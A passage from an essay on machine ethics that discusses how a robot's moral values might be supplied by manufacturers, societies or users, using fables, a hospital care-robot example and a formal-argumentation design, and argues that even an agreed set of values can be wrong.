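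It also means somebody else has to supply the morality. Fisher and colleagues worry that a manufacturer may impose one culture's values on another. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest learning how a society ranks its values from its court decisions and stories, but the same choice can fit several values. The ant would show compassion by feeding the grasshopper, but its refusal may show justice, because the grasshopper knew that winter was coming. The father in the parable of the prodigal son faces much the same choice as the ant and decides the opposite way. A designer who learned from both stories would still have to decide which one applied.

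These methods may also leave several acceptable rankings. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that choosing one for every agent would impose the designer's view, and they think some variety could be useful. Variety seems reasonable in a simulated society, but less so on a hospital ward, where a robot's response to Ben refusing help shouldn't depend on which robot is on duty.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes a design in which the manufacturer, society and the users contribute their moral views, and the machine uses formal argumentation to reach an agreement among them. This is fairer than leaving everything to the manufacturer, but the agreement can still be wrong. If the manufacturer, the hospital and most of the patients agreed that confused old men may be left on the floor until the medicine round is over, the robot could apply that rule using any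 of these logics without making an error in its reasoning.
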